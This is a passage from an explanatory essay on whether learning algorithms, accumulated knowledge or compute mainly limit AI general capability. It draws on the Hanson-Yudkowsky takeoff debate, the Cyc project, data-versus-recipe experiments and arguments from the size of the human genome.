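# Whether algorithms or accumulated knowledge limit the general capability of AI

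## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A modern AI system gets its abilities from data, an algorithm for learning from that data, and the computing power to run the algorithm. Researchers disagree about which of these mainly limits how capable such systems can become. Hashimoto asks in *Back to the future*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, whether the major bottleneck is algorithms, data or compute.

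Suppose a laboratory has a fixed budget and wants a model that is good at as many things as possible. It can hire people to find a better method of learning, or it can pay for better material to learn from, such as cleaner text, harder problems with checked answers, and recordings of experts at work. The question is which would improve the model's general ability more. Builders of open models already face a version of this choice. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argues that they put most of their computing budget into one final training run and too little into preparing the data.

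The choice between algorithms and accumulated knowledge is older than language models. Banko and Brill (2001) observed in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* that researchers were still comparing algorithms on a million words or fewer, although hundreds of billions were available online. They trained several learning methods on far more text to pick the right word from a set that people confuse (such as "then" and "than"), and suggested that bigger collections of text might help the field more than cleverer methods. *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates* tested that suggestion on a billion words and found that the estimated frequencies of many words stabilized, but some did not.

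### How a language model gets its ability

Most of the evidence concerns large language models. A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, with a fixed scheme for combining them with an input text to produce an output. In pretraining, the first stage, the weights start out random and a training program adjusts them in a loop, which Greene (2026) describes in *Compression and Intelligence*. The model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word). A formula scores those probabilities against the token that actually came next. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely, and repeats the process on more text.

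That score is the loss. Raschka (2026) explains it in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39. If more training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss drops to about 0.69. The pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average over all the tokens of a text, and lower is better. Developers compute it on text kept out of training, because a model could otherwise score well by memorizing.

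With logarithms to base 2, the same quantity counts the bits needed to store the text. For example, "chocolate" takes two bits at a probability of 0.25 and one bit at 0.5. A model that predicts text better can therefore compress it into fewer bits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds that the many other techniques in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes out of this one process.

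A model fresh from pretraining continues text but does not reliably answer questions or finish jobs. Developers train it to do these things in later stages, together called post-training. The important stage here is reinforcement learning, in which the developer sets a task, such as a mathematics problem or a programming exercise, and has the model attempt it many times. Nobody has to write out a solution, because a program checks the attempts and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make attempts like the ones that passed more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists solving science problems, writing code and being helpful and honest among the things models learn at this stage.

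Post-training adds a lot to capability. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examines open-weight reasoning models. With pretraining loss held constant, their capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95% interval 35% to 75%). Raschka says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. That division is probably too simple, because a model that has practised on many programming problems may well have learned things that no web page contained.

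### The terms

The learning algorithm is the procedure that turns data and computation into ability. Domingos, in *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, divides a learning algorithm into a representation (the set of functions it can learn), an evaluation (the score that separates good functions from bad ones) and an optimization method (the way it searches for a high-scoring function). In a language model, these correspond roughly to the network's architecture, the loss, and the rule for updating the weights. The term also covers the wider training method, including reinforcement learning.

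Accumulated knowledge means the facts, skills and examples a system has absorbed or that people have given it. Text is the largest source, but demonstrations, the system's own experience and rules hand-written by engineers also count.

Compute is the amount of arithmetic that training takes. Its unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one multiplication. A common approximation for pretraining is

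C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out the correction. A model with one billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens thus uses about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Frontier runs are much bigger. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the largest probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Outside researchers who want to test an idea usually have to work at a tiny fraction of that, which will matter for how far their results carry.

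General capability is the hardest of these terms to define. It means ability across a wide range of tasks, including ones the developers did not have in mind, and nobody can measure it directly. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a working substitute that combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro at about 159 in March 2026. The scale's spacing depends on the statistical model behind it, so a ten-point gap may not represent the same difference in ability at the bottom of the scale as at the top.

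### Past gains, the next dollar and the ceiling

People who argue about "the bottleneck" are often answering different questions. Some ask which input explains the gains so far, some which would help most if a developer had a little more of it today, and others which sets a limit that no amount of the other inputs can overcome. These questions can have very different answers, as a hypothetical bakery shows.

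The bakery needs both flour and oven room, and neither can replace the other, so the scarcer one limits its output. Ten years ago it had enough flour and oven room to bake 100 loaves a day. Today it has enough flour for 1,000 but oven room for only 400, so it bakes 400. Extra flour or extra ovens alone would have left it at 100 loaves, so there is no sensible way to divide the credit for the 300 additional loaves between them. The next dollar should go on ovens, because the bakery already has more flour than it can bake. But suppose it can buy as many ovens as it likes, while the region's only mill can grind enough flour for at most 1,200 loaves a day. Then flour limits how much the bakery can eventually bake, even though it has too much flour now.

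In a second version of the example, only fuel limits output, the ovens burn wood or gas, and a unit of either bakes one loaf. Ten years ago the bakery burned 100 units of wood; today it burns 350 of wood and 50 of gas. The credit is easy to divide because 250 of the extra loaves came from wood and 50 from gas. Yet if gas is now the cheaper fuel, the bakery should spend its next dollar on gas, even though wood contributed more to past growth. And if the forest is nearly used up but gas is plentiful, the shortage of wood doesn't limit output, because the ovens can burn gas instead.

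A bottleneck is the input whose increase, with the others held fixed, would raise capability most, so the term best fits the question about the next dollar. But much of the published evidence is about past gains. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, though they credited growth in compute with the larger part of the overall improvement. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, an experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, combined model recipes and text collections from different years at the same compute budgets, up to 10^19 FLOP. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

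It may not be possible to divide the credit this way. The geneticist Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 paper, doubted a similar exercise with genes and environment. If two men each lay bricks, one can count the bricks to find how much of the wall each built. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to divide the credit by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. In the Patel-site experiment, simply adding an effect for the recipe to an effect for the data accounted for 88% of the variation in scores, which looks more like the case of two bricklayers. This only partly answers Lewontin's doubt, because the result comes from one small compute budget and one set of fairly easy tests, and he also warned that such a division can change when the mix of conditions changes. According to the experiment's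 own discussion, the main contribution of recipes may have been to keep very large training runs from breaking down, which a comparison at small, equal budgets cannot detect.

Past progress is also a poor guide to where the next dollar is best spent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets OpenAI's published losses as showing that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. If so, nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training, except in GPT-4.5, a larger model. Someone who projected that trend forward would have advised OpenAI to stop investing in pretraining. But Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from the same figures that the loss began to fall about seven times faster from early 2026.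 The test text was a small sample of OpenAI's own code, so the exact size of the acceleration is somewhat uncertain.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues fixed the amount of text and asked how good a model could get if compute were free. The usual responses, repeating the text more often and enlarging the model, eventually make the model worse, because it fits quirks of its training text that do not carry over to new text. Penalizing large weights about 30 times more strongly than is standard prevented this. The loss then fell steadily towards a fixed value as the model grew, and Kim and colleagues took that value as the best their recipe could do with that text. The data therefore limited how good the model could get with a given recipe, but a better learning algorithm can raise that limit.

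### Where knowledge and algorithm run together

Knowledge and algorithms, which have been treated separately so far, overlap in practice. The 2019 text collection in the Patel-site experiment consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For the 2025 collection, engineers trained a classifier, a small learned program, to predict which text would improve a model, and used it to filter the web. Most of the collections are selections from the same public archive of web pages. So although the twelvefold gain counts as a data gain, much of it came from using an algorithm to better sort what people had already written. Epoch AI, in its newsletter, prefers the term "software progress" for improvements in algorithms and data together, and calls the more common "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer.

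Compute can also be mistaken for data. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of BERT's training compute. The 3% figure doesn't include the compute used to train BERT itself.

The distinction between algorithms and accumulated knowledge is even less clear inside a trained model. The same weights store facts, such as the date of a battle, and methods, such as how to add two numbers, with no partition between them. Some of these methods are, by any reasonable definition, ways to learn. For example, a capable model given a page of grammar for an invented language and a few translated sentences can often translate new ones without any change to its weights. The model acquired this skill in pretraining, so it is also accumulated knowledge.

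Reinforcement learning depends on the same overlap. It can only reinforce attempts that succeed, so a model that always fails gives it nothing to reinforce. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that the recent breakthrough in reinforcement learning was substantially a breakthrough in data, because pretrained models had become good enough to succeed some of the time.

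The two terms also overlap because every algorithm has some knowledge built in from the start. Domingos gives the example of learning a rule that assigns a yes or no to each combination of 100 yes-or-no variables. There are 2^100 combinations, roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros. A million examples give the answers for a million of them. For the rest, the learner can do no better than guess at random unless it assumes something, such as that similar cases tend to have similar answers. Data alone cannot supply that assumption, so the designer builds it in.

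The original question is still meaningful. Paying physicians to write out thousands of diagnoses is different from paying researchers to invent a new optimizer, even if both results end up as numbers in the same file. They take different amounts of time, and rivals can copy one more easily than the other.

### Why the answer matters

Those differences are why people outside the laboratories care. If capability depends mainly on a huge stock of particular knowledge, it should grow gradually and in many places, because no single group can gather all that knowledge quickly. If it depends mainly on the learning algorithm, one group could find a much better one, apply it to existing data and machines, and pull far ahead in a short time. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, on the LessWrong Wiki, catalogues a 2008 exchange in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky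 argued over how likely such a sudden takeoff was. If compute is the limit, the pace depends on chips, electricity and capital, and whoever has the most of them will lead.

Progress that depends on data isn't necessarily gradual. AI systems are starting to do AI research, including making training data. Epoch AI raises the possibility that automated researchers could set off runaway improvement just by building better practice environments for reinforcement learning. Progress through data would then be fast, and it could happen inside one company.

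## The case that accumulated knowledge is the limit

The 2008 blog debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013), began with an imaginary company called UberTool. The company owns a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

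The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that a missing idea was to blame. He wrote that most tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users before they work well.

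When Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Robin Hanson objected that "intelligence" just means an ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many of them. He argued that brains and computers do these tasks by combining specialized modules, and that a system able to do almost anything probably needs thousands of good ones, so there is "no one place to improve it". Hanson expects superintelligence to develop as industry did, through thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Someone in the year 1000 who had heard only that industry was coming, and that it needed iron and coal, might instead have expected a blacksmith to forge the whole thing in his workshop.

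*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's comparison of brains to cities and ecosystems, where many capable details matter more than the overall plan. Hanson adds that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. But those years ended about two decades before he wrote, so they are weak evidence about the neural networks behind today's systems.

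Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, traced the disagreement to the size of the undiscovered insights into thinking. If a few of them are very powerful, a team that found one could build an AI that was better at finding the next, and after a few weeks that AI might know more than the rest of the world combined. Hanson thinks such insights are rare, because most of the value in other technologies came from many small innovations. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records that he still thought so in 2019, partly because a few famous papers account for only a small share of all citations. He added that examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system could change his mind.

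Yudkowsky had reason to expect something more unified, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, as if some general feature of the brain were at work. Hanson replied that test scores would show a common factor even if the brain's modules were unrelated, as long as each task used many of them. If a brain had 100 modules whose quality varied independently from person to person, and each task drew equally on 50 of them picked at random, two tasks would share about 25 modules, and people's scores on them would have a correlation of about 0.5. A core would produce the same pattern, so the test scores don't show whether intelligence has one.

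### Cyc, the attempt to write common sense by hand

Douglas Lenat came to a similar view by building programs that made discoveries. His Automated Mathematician of 1976 started with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb for deciding which new concepts to explore. It arrived at the prime numbers, among other concepts, and then stopped producing interesting ones. His next program, EURISKO, could also invent new rules of thumb, but it had similar limits. Lenat concluded that AI programs learned slowly mainly because they had so little knowledge.

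In 1984 Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd began Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples of what went into it: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Textbooks don't state such things, yet readers rely on them all the time. Readers use this kind of knowledge to tell that "they" means the police in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", but means the demonstrators if "feared" is changed to "advocated".

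Lenat held that statistics about which words occur together could not settle such cases. A program therefore needed common sense to learn from text, but had no easy way to get it except by learning from text. His solution was to "prime the pump" with about a million handwritten statements. He hoped that from the mid-1990s Cyc would have enough knowledge to read and learn for itself.

The staff wrote the statements in a formal logic so that a program could chain them together. Each statement held by default within a stated context. For example, you usually can't see a person's heart, but a heart surgeon can. The program compared arguments for and against a conclusion, mostly without numerical probabilities. General rules greatly reduced the number of entries the staff had to type. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, and listing the pairs separately would have required something like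 a million entries such as "surgeons are rarely masons". The staff instead entered one rule, that two professions are more or less independent unless one is a type of the other, and about a thousand entries such as "surgeons are doctors".

Hanson defended Cyc in December 2008. Yudkowsky admired EURISKO but thought Lenat had wasted his time since, and Hanson replied that anyone who admired EURISKO that much should take seriously the lesson Lenat drew from it. In Hanson's account, AI researchers kept starting from scratch when they could have pooled what they had. He said that any project as large as Cyc would make some debatable choices, and that he knew of no other knowledge base as large and integrated. He also argued that if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat believed, serious AI projects should want to import Cyc's.

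Yudkowsky objected that Cyc contained almost no knowledge to import. His test was to replace every English name in it with an arbitrary label, so that "the cat is on the mat" becomes something like "G1757 has relation G1758 to G1759", and see what the program could still do. A chess program would play exactly as well as before, but he thought Cyc would retain at most a grasp of a few simple mathematical objects. This test is less damaging than it looks, because a large enough web of relations may fit only one interpretation, much as a long coded message usually has only one sensible decoding. Language models also start with arbitrary labels, the numbers that represent tokens in training, and they learn a great deal from the relations among them.

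The project's results did more damage to this case. According to *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025), Cyc took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years to accumulate some 30 million assertions, and the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came. Cyc did find customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a version that flagged a possible case of insider dealing after inferring that two people who had sat next to each other several years earlier must know each other. According to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, the CIA and the Cleveland Clinic, among others, asked for its help, and Lenat later proposed joining an engine like Cyc to language models. But Hanson's own test was whether the developers of the most capable systems would need to import Cyc's knowledge, and they have not.

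By 2011 Hanson granted that Cyc still didn't learn fast, but suggested that it might have too little content, or the wrong content or format. That may be true, but the same could be said of any knowledge base that fails, which makes the theory behind Cyc hard to refute. Lenat had been more willing to rely on evidence, writing in a passage quoted in *A Community driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that nobody knew whether Cyc was necessary and that the question "will be settled empirically".

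Language models have largely settled the question for the purpose Lenat had in mind. He was right that a program needs to know something about police and demonstrators to work out who "they" are, but wrong about how it could acquire that knowledge. Language models now handle such sentences easily. They picked up the necessary common sense by predicting ordinary text, even though hardly anyone states it outright there, and nobody had to enter a base of knowledge by hand first. This counts against hand-coding more than against the importance of knowledge, but it is also awkward for Hanson, because the main thing Cyc lacked was a good way to learn.

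### What people had that other apes lacked

In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson credited culture for human dominance of the planet, arguing that human ancestors pulled ahead once they could accumulate innovations by passing them on. Language made the copying more precise, and free hands gave people more use for what they copied. Chimpanzees also pass on some tricks, but in his view not enough. Yudkowsky instead credits a difference in brain design, which he thinks matters much more than size, though human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains.

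He adds that culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, and a toy calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose each generation invents one new skill and passes on a fraction r of the skills it inherited. The stock settles at 1/(1 − r) skills, which is 2 if half the skills survive each generation, 10 if 90% survive, and 100 if 99% survive. If nothing is lost, the stock grows forever. A modest improvement in copying can therefore greatly increase what a species knows, without anyone becoming much better at inventing.

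The later jumps in human history fit Hanson's account well. Farming and industry sped up growth enormously, and neither required a new kind of brain. Hanson thinks the key to both was a better way to spread innovations. He says science needed enough people communicating with one another, and that earlier attempts at something similar probably failed because they were too small. During the live debate in 2011, he imagined giving a group of people a better brain design and leaving them in a forest by themselves. He argued that the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it could draw on a much larger stock of knowledge.

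But all of these revolutions happened to a species that could already learn by being told. Yudkowsky replies that the capacity for culture was itself an architectural change. People could build up all that content because of how their brains work, and animals without such brains could not. Nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France. In the toy calculation, r depends partly on the brain.

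Hanson's partial answer is that chimpanzees may be useless as workers because they refuse to take orders, not because they lack the intelligence, since people have domesticated very few animal species. That could explain why chimpanzees don't pick fruit for wages, but it explains much less well why they can't learn geography.

In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said that research on human uniqueness points to several modest brain improvements behind language and culture, and that evidence of important architectural differences from other primates would influence his view. So he accepts that the brain changed and disputes only how much. This defence is weaker than it seems, because if a few modest changes were enough to start cultural accumulation, a few modest changes to an AI system might also have very large effects, which is close to what Yudkowsky expects.

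The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that we can infer much about AI from the human case. In a published conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021) discussed the argument that AI will take off suddenly because humans did. Ngo had found it fairly compelling until he looked at the details. He now thought the human takeoff came partly from a sharp cultural shift that AI training will not contain. Our ancestors had nobody to learn culture from, and would have developed more gradually if another intelligent species had been around to teach them. AI systems, by contrast, are entering a world where people can do whatever the systems cannot yet do.

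Yudkowsky replied that AI will have advantages with no human parallel. One can't enlarge a brain or join it to others at will, but it may be possible to keep running more of an AI. He also thought Ngo had drawn the wrong general lesson. He argued that because human history contained an odd threshold, the history of AI will probably contain odd thresholds of its own. This is a fair reason not to assume a smooth path, but it doesn't show where the thresholds are.

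Ngo's point also makes it harder to infer from human history that progress limited by knowledge must be slow. People needed many generations to build their culture because they had to invent it, whereas a language model learns much of the written part in a single training run. If knowledge is the limit, one might expect AI to advance quickly through what people have recorded and slow down only when it needs knowledge that no one has recorded.

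### Buying knowledge for language models

Beren Millidge made the modern version of the case in August 2025, drawing mostly on experience in the field. The main example compares Meta's Llama 2 language models from 2023 with Alibaba's Qwen3 models from 2025. Millidge describes their architecture and training setup as practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge attributes the difference almost entirely to the data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions targeted at the abilities its developers wanted.

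This comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of data quality. Millidge notes that the Qwen3 dataset is also bigger, and for a model of a given size, more tokens mean more compute. Qwen3's developers also used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which Millidge counts as the main algorithmic advance of recent years. A cleaner test is to train models with old and new recipes, each on both old and new data. Millidge proposed this test, and the later experiment on Patel's site was a small-scale version of it.

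Millidge also points to laboratories' spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, two suppliers of training data, each had revenue of about $1 billion, and Millidge believes most of it came from the big AI laboratories. Some of the money pays doctors and people with PhDs to write questions with sample answers and reasoning. Laboratories also want practice environments for models, such as near-perfect copies of the Airbnb or Amazon website, and recordings of people using them. They still spend considerably less on all this than on compute. The spending shows that laboratories expect good data to be worth the money, but it can't show that data limits them more than anything else.

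This looks to Millidge like a return to expert systems, the programs of the 1970s and 1980s in which engineers wrote specialists' rules as code. Lenat described Cyc as an expert system whose specialty was everyday life. Experts now supply worked examples instead of rules, and the training program adjusts the model to imitate those examples. Nobody has to translate what the experts know into logic, the step on which Cyc's staff spent most of their time.

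It is also unclear what kind of ability the money buys. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have coached it for an exam since birth, and Llama 2 to one who has come from the jungle with no coaching. The coached child does far better on the exam even if the two are equally gifted. Llama 2 probably knows more about some subjects that nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

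Millidge credits data with most of the recent gains but suspects that algorithms set the limit, which is not what Hanson's argument would suggest. If developers have to supply examples of every skill, Millidge reasons, today's systems probably still lack "the critical core of learning" that a general AI would need. Covering every human skill this way would be slow and enormously expensive, and the need to do so made Millidge expect general AI slightly later.

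### Which side language models support

Both sides of the 2008 debate can find support in language models. In 2008 Hanson stressed how much of human power lies in inherited knowledge, including habits and skills that nobody writes down. In 2011 he predicted that the abilities of future superintelligences would come "mainly from vast mental content and computational resources", with architecture a minor addition. The most general AI systems built so far learn from a large share of what people have written, and their developers put great effort into choosing the mix of training data, such as how much of it should be computer code.

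Some scholars go further than Hanson. In *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2026) describes generative AI as information retrieval and synthesis, and as mechanized tradition, because people write in inherited formulas and the models reproduce them. In *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, Farrell recalls an article he wrote with Shalizi and two others, in which they argued that language models are cultural and social technologies, not autonomous agents on the way to general intelligence. Shalizi's evidence includes methods for measuring how much each training document influenced a given answer. These methods can show that an answer depends on the training text, but much of what a well-read person says also depends on what they have read. A new combination of old material can also be a discovery, so calling the process synthesis doesn't show that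 its capability is limited.

Yudkowsky argues that the same models support his side because their design is so simple. People have brain regions for vision and movement but none for designing cars, and they design cars anyway. He took this as a hint that one general design can cover many fields. He says Hanson expected builders to train many separate systems that didn't generalize, and that GPT-3 then turned out to be simpler and broader than even he had argued it could be. It is hard to find such a clear forecast in his side of the original debate, though he did say there that an AI able to match people at something like biological research would also be able to learn many other jobs.

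Yudkowsky has also described GPT-3 in a way that is hard to reconcile with using it as evidence that a simple architecture generalizes. In his conversation with Ngo, he said that what GPT-3, a far weaker model than today's, could do with economics was "remixed and regurgitated sentences", which had little to do with a talent for science. When Ngo asked about a future model that could hold its own against an economics professor, Yudkowsky asked whether its points would be new or ones it had read on the internet. If GPT-3's breadth came mostly from remixing what it had read, it is weaker evidence of generalization and stronger evidence that content matters.

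Hanson also has a failed prediction to explain. He expected AI systems that could use Cyc to arrive well before any that could use ordinary human writing, because Cyc was much more orderly. A commenter on his post asked whether the idea was that an AI would skip databases like Cyc and go straight to Wikipedia, scanned books and the open web, which is more or less what happened. One training method, applied to messy text, produced abilities that Hanson had expected people to build module by module.

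Hanson predicted better than Yudkowsky whether AI systems could share what they learn, which matters a great deal if knowledge is the limit. He expected designs to converge, as they do in most industries, and sharing to become easier as a result. Yudkowsky thought two AIs that formed their concepts separately would in effect think in different languages. Most developers have since settled on one network design, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with images and speech as well as text. Directly combining what two trained models have learned is harder and tends to work only when both began from the same weights.

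The claim that a general system needs a vast stock of human knowledge has therefore held up much better than the claim that it needs thousands of separately built parts. Yudkowsky was right to reject the second claim, but the best support for his belief that a good enough design could skip most human knowledge comes from narrow systems such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games. Nobody has yet built a broadly capable system without using recorded human knowledge. Still, the amount of text that language models need supports Hanson only if a better algorithm could not learn as much from far less text.

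## The case that the learning algorithm is the limit

A few months before the debate with Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky published *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story about how much a good enough thinker could learn from very little data. In the story, the average IQ on Earth is 140 by our standards, and people with Einstein's potential are a thousand times as common. One night, stars begin to change brightness, one each second, up or down by a factor of exactly 256. Astronomers record the changes as ones and zeros. When the flickering stops after about a month and a half, they have 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, about the size of a small photograph.

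Researchers soon notice that the sequence nearly repeats itself at regular intervals, as it would if it described a grid of cells row by row. After years of work they have two serious theories. The grid may be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it may be a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that changes by fixed rules. A second grid arrives ten years after the first. Its first 128 bits refute the leading automaton theories, because they seem to show the same objects after a small movement. The researchers use the third grid to learn how the movements themselves change, and they correct their physics. The fifth grid looks almost exactly as they expected.

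The senders turn out to be aliens who are much slower and less intelligent than the people in the story and are patiently trying to teach them the word "rock". The aliens represent us, and the people represent a future AI. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligent AI with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple.

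### What twenty answers can settle

The story relies on the same arithmetic as the game Twenty Questions. On average, a yes-or-no answer rules out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so n answers can separate at most 2^n of them. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no observations could therefore single out one theory from about a million. Half a megabyte of data can hold 4,194,304 such answers, so it could in principle separate 2^4,194,304 theories, a number with more than a million digits.

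To reach this limit, a learner needs informative observations, a list of theories that includes the true one, and enough computation to work out what each theory predicts. Yudkowsky's ideal is Solomonoff induction, a method that considers every theory a computer could run, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and updates those weights with each new observation. It would need infinite computing power.

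Most observations are much less informative than a good question. A yes-or-no answer halves the possibilities only if both answers were equally likely. A learner that is already 99% sure of each answer gains about 0.08 bits per observation on average, so it needs about 250 observations to learn as much as it would from twenty good questions. No amount of data can distinguish theories that predict the same data. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity and Newton's theory differ by about one part in a billion. Over a one-metre drop, that is roughly a nanometre, while one webcam pixel might cover a millimetre. Yudkowsky says only that relativity would be on the AI's list, perhaps below Newton's theory. Even if he is right, the AI could not find out which theory was correct without an observation on which their predictions differ.

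Coming up with the right theory is a separate problem from choosing among theories. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that Einstein had too little data for anyone to reach general relativity by generalizing from it, so he first had to invent the theory's premises. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem by considering every computable theory. A real learner can consider only some theories, and its algorithm largely determines which.

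*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes how Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave an AI model data from several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model inferred a different law of gravity for each system, and all of them were wrong. Yet in 2009, according to Science Focus, a program at Cornell recovered Newton's second law from the motion of a pendulum. The Cornell program searched for equations built from simple parts, so a law like Newton's was easy for it to find. Simulated orbits contain plenty of information about gravity, so Mullainathan's model probably failed because of how it learned. This is good evidence that the algorithm is the limit, although the Cornell researchers also gave their program something physicists had learned from experience, that short equations are a good place to look.

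Tests with old texts are harder to interpret. 张 also describes a language model trained only on text from before 1900. Given the physical clues that led to relativity and quantum theory, it mostly failed, though it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. A poor learning algorithm could explain the failure, but so could the small amount of surviving text from before 1900. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, set an easier test for a model trained on text from before 1931. Given some example Python programs and a hundred tries at each programming problem, the model solved some of the problems. Errors in dating the training texts complicate such tests, and according to 张 this model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

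The story is least practical in the amount of computation it assumes. Its researchers make up for scarce data by having nearly all of the planet's best minds spend ten years on each half-megabyte. Each extra bit of data can double the number of theories a learner can tell apart, and so double the number it has to search. Twenty bits can pick one theory out of a million, but a learner that checks them one by one has to work out a million sets of predictions, and forty bits would mean a trillion. A clever algorithm can sometimes avoid this. If the theories differ in twenty separate details that the learner can test one at a time, twenty checks are enough. Nobody knows how often real problems can be broken up this way. Yudkowsky would bet that no mind, however intelligent, will come close to the theoretical limit.

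The people in the story also start with a lot of mathematics, including the geometry they use to interpret the grid. Yudkowsky replies that mathematicians can invent such tools without seeing anything like them in nature, as Riemann did with the geometry that Einstein later used. That's true, but Riemann built on some two thousand years of other people's geometry, so mathematics is still accumulated knowledge, even if it needs few observations of the world.

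### The size of the genome

People are general learners, and the size of their genome puts an upper limit on how complicated the design of a general learner has to be. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it takes two bits to store, and the whole genome takes about 775 megabytes. An adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections. Even at one bit each, listing them would take about 12,500 gigabytes, some 16,000 times as much as the genome can hold. The genome is therefore too small to describe a finished adult mind, so it can only describe how to grow a brain that learns most of what it needs.

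Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that the brain's learning method must be fairly simple because the genome is small. He adds that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, and that the same brain design let people invent farming, science and rockets, which have little to do with life on the savannah.

But a short recipe can be very hard to find. The combination of a safe is only a few digits long, yet a thief may need weeks to discover it. The genome stores only the results of more than 500 million years of evolution of animal nervous systems, so its small size doesn't show how much search was needed to find them. Those results may also include more than a learning method. At a megabyte per book, 775 megabytes could hold several hundred books, which leaves plenty of room for inborn knowledge about faces, falling objects or spoken language.

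Children also grow up among adults who already know things and spend years choosing what to teach them and in what order. Byrnes's partial answer is that children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with a new sign language, whereas a language model trained on text without grammar would never start producing grammar. The Nicaraguan children show that people can build something complex without an example to copy. But they did it as a community, and a language is far from all that a child learns from a culture.

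The genome argument also doesn't settle how much data a general learner needs. The program that trains a language model is far shorter than the genome, but it still needs a vast amount of text. So a short learner can be general, but whether it can be general with little data depends on how much data children take in, which researchers have tried to measure. Hanson's point about farming and industry applies here too, since human abilities grew enormously while the brain's learning algorithm stayed more or less the same.

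### Byrnes's simple learner

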